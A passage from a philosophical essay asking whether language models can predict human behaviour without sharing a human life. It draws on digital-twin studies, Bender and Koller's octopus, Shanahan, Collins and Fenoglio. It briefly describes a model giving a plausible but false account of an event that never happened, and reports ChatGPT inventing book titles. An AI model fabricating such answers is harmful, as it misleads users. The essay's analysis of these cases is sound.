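Another of Ahn and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the model's lack of a human life isn't the reason for these failures. They fitted a regression, a formula that adds up a person's earlier answers with suitable weights, and it accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation, compared with 5 per cent for the twins. The formula had an advantage, because it could learn from other people's answers to the same question. But it has no language or form of life, so predicting better than the twins did doesn't require sharing a life with anybody.

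The twins were also much better at some questions than others. They predicted a fair part of how individuals differed in their support for particular policies, but almost none of how they differed on some other questions. We would expect this if we could learn a good deal about Ruth's views on taxes, but very little about her and pigeons, from a record of her age, income and politics. Her colleagues learned about the pigeons on walks to lunch with her, partly because they shared a life with her but mainly because they were there when the pigeon landed.

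### The octopus and the bear

The best-known argument that language models lack something essential is about meaning, but it also includes a prediction about behaviour. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies by noticing which words follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

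For a while A notices nothing, because most of their talk is friendly chat. Then she invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it has seen B say "Cool idea, great job!" in reply to similar messages, so it sends that. A is satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally a bear attacks her, and she asks B how to make a weapon from some sticks she has. Bender and Koller say the octopus will now fail, because helping her requires it to connect words with things.

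Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate. This relation is like a table with two columns, one for sentences and one for the intentions behind them. Someone who sees only the sentences, however many there are, never sees the intention paired with any of them. They conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning and would fail any sufficiently sensitive test.

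"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) imagines an octopus that learns language only by intercepting messages between two stranded islanders, A and B, and then impersonates B. The paper predicts that the octopus couldn't help if A asked how to fend off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller tried the bear request on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Their prediction looked safe then, but it has since failed. Current chatbots respond to such requests with relevant advice about bears and sticks, and can also suggest improvements to a coconut catapult, another of A's projects. A's generosity as a listener can't explain this. She can read sense into a vague reply like "Cool idea, great job!", but her interpretation doesn't determine whether the advice she follows keeps the bear away.

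The prediction failed partly because the octopus had only overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes survival manuals and probably arguments about what to do in an emergency. Text also carries more information about the world than the story suggests, since language models can arrange colours and musical notes roughly as people do.

Two parts of Bender and Koller's argument still hold. They say that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. A model that handles only text can't either, and models that can have also learned from pictures, so they aren't the text-only systems the argument describes. Useful advice from a model also doesn't settle whether it grasps meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, because they could say that it has copied the sentences of people who did.

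The catapult example also shows that an accurate prediction of what someone would say can be a false or dishonest answer. Suppose A asks what happened when B built the catapult. A good enough octopus would reply that the rope kept slipping, which may be exactly what B would have said. The reply would predict B perfectly, but it would be false, and perhaps a lie, because nobody had built anything.

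### A world in common

Drawing on Wittgenstein, Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that children learn to talk among people with whom they share a world, and that adult conversation still depends on sharing one. Suppose Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. Bob knows that Alice is asking, that she will hear his answer and that she may believe it. If she doubts him, they can look at a map. A simple chatbot may give the same answer, but Shanahan argues that it can't take full part in our practice of judging claims true or false, because it doesn't live in the world where we check them.

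Some readers took this to mean that a chatbot could never have beliefs. Shanahan replied in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. In his example, someone asks whether a pot across the room is full, and a person can walk over, look in and come back with the answer. Shanahan thinks words like "belief" have their original use in situations like this. He thinks we can be less cautious about using the word as systems gain cameras, web access and bodies that move.

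A simple chatbot can't tell us whether the pot is full because it can't check the pot. A friend on the telephone can't tell us either. Unlike the friend, the chatbot has never looked into any pot, but Shanahan's argument gives no reason to think that this makes it worse at guessing what people will say or do about one.

Harry Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, denies that reading the internet amounts to growing up in a society, even though he has argued that people can learn to understand a practice through talk alone, and language models learn from little else. Children learn the difference between truth and lies at home, in what he calls primary socialisation, before they learn any specialist subject. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six of his books. One had the wrong date and a mistake in its title, one didn't seem to exist, and two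 were other people's books with altered titles.

Collins now accepts that machines learn in a way much closer to human socialisation than older programs did, and he allows that models able to follow speech and recognise objects might one day acquire something like a childhood. His example is weak evidence that they need one. A well-brought-up student who had to list Collins's books from memory, and couldn't say "I don't know", might do much the same. Collins can answer that the student would at least feel uneasy about it.

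*More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts such failures into 13 kinds and classes six of them as simple technical mistakes. Anyone who wants to blame an error on missing socialisation has to rule out those six first.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that conversation between people and language models is one-sided, however capable the models become, because only humans decide whether an answer is correct, only humans are accountable for it, and it matters only if people take it up. Fenoglio relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes talk as a game in which speakers keep track of one another's commitments. If Bob tells Alice that the bridge is safe, she can ask him why he thinks so and blame him if it isn't. A model that produces the same sentence has no reputation to lose.

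Fenoglio says that no behaviour could show that a model had joined this game, because joining depends on its position among people and not on what it can do. He leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position. Accurate predictions are a kind of behaviour, so they can't show that a model has joined either. But his argument gives us no reason to expect a model's predictions to be inaccurate, since a racing tipster can pick winners even if nobody trusts him or holds him to his word.

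### Borrowed lives and human correction

The obvious reply to all these arguments is that language models learn from text written by people. A lion's roars come from the lives of lions, but the people who wrote this text have raised children, lost jobs and been frightened by birds. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare such models to writing, print and internet search, which also give people access to what others have created. On this view, asking whether a model shares our form of life is a little like asking whether a library does. A library can't understand anyone, but readers can use it to learn how people behave.

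The reply works best for what people write down. Winch's clerk, who could count Chinese characters without knowing that they were writing, had only their frequencies, whereas a model has millions of connected accounts of what people did and why, from which it can learn that people who fear birds avoid parks. These accounts may help much less with things that everybody in a group knows but nobody writes down. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) discuss such a case, comparing how language models gather data with how physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves.

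To turn a language model into a chatbot, companies also have people rate its replies, then train it to give more of the kind those raters prefer. Collins calls this kind of human intervention retrospective socialisation. Wittgenstein's teacher similarly guides a pupil by approval and rejection, but the pupil has already spent years among people, while the model has learned about them only from text.

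But training on human judgments may make models worse at predicting people. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's health care. They also answered factual questions more accurately. Peng and colleagues mention this training as one possible cause, along with the text the models first learned from and the standing instructions that companies give them. The explanation is plausible, because people who correct a chatbot teach it to answer as a helpful assistant should, which may differ from how a particular person would answer.

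The twins also seem to have learned from what psychologists write. People tend to keep the option a form has preselected. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment, but not in a new one designed to test for it. Similarly, a visitor who has read a lot about a country might expect its inhabitants to behave as they do in the guidebook.

### What a designer may conclude

If a company's model accurately predicts customers' answers in a test on people and questions it hadn't seen before, the company can reasonably expect similar accuracy with similar people and questions. It could then use the model to drop the least promising of twenty advertisements before showing the rest to real customers. The company would still need to check the model's accuracy for each group, since Peng and colleagues' digital twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or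 strong political views.

The company can't infer from this that the model can predict what Ruth in particular will say, because a model can do very well by predicting the average. It also can't assume that the model will behave like a customer if left to browse and buy by itself, given that Centaur failed to switch slot machines.

Accurate prediction also wouldn't show that the model follows anybody. A much better twin that got every one of Ruth's answers right, including the one about robins, would be in the position of the customers who know exactly when the bed salesman will put the bag on his head. To follow Ruth, in the sense of finding her fear intelligible, it would have to be able to imagine being frightened like that, and its accuracy is not evidence either way.

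Whether a model can get on with Ruth is a separate question, which we could test by letting them talk. She might find a chatbot easier company than colleagues who coo at her. Mollema (2024), in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User*, quotes the philosopher Martin Stokhof's suggestion that people who grow up with AI much as they grow up with one another will develop the same attitudes towards AI as towards people. If he is right, people may one day be entirely at ease with machines that have never felt fear.

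### Errors that a missing life would cause

A language model's mistakes in predicting what a person will do don't prove that the model lacks a form of life. It may have had too little information about the person, used that information badly, or learned to be too polite. Researchers would need to give people the same task to separate these causes.

Researchers could give some of the survey answers from each of a few hundred residents of one town to three predictors: a neighbour who has never met the resident, a well-read foreigner who has never visited the country, and a language model. Each would predict the resident's other answers. Suppose the neighbours predicted 30 per cent of the reliable differences between residents, and the foreigners and the model 10 per cent each. Since all three had the same information about each resident, the neighbours' advantage would probably come from living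 as the residents do. If the neighbours also managed only 10 per cent, the more likely problem would be too little information in the answers provided, and a regression could show whether the predictors had missed anything in them.

This would test the cultural reading of "form of life" but not the biological one, because the foreigner has a human body too. On the biological reading, foreigners and neighbours should both beat the model, especially on questions about things like tiredness, pain or being crowded on a train. Sensory ratings provide slight evidence for this, since models have agreed with people least about movement, though the questions may partly explain that result.

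If Collins is right, models should do worst on questions about things people learn by talking and working together but rarely write down, such as which colleague's warnings everyone ignores. Training on more text of the usual kind shouldn't help much, but training on recordings of those conversations should. Researchers would have to identify these questions beforehand. Otherwise they could attribute any mistake to the model not sharing people's lives, and any success to somebody having written the answer down.
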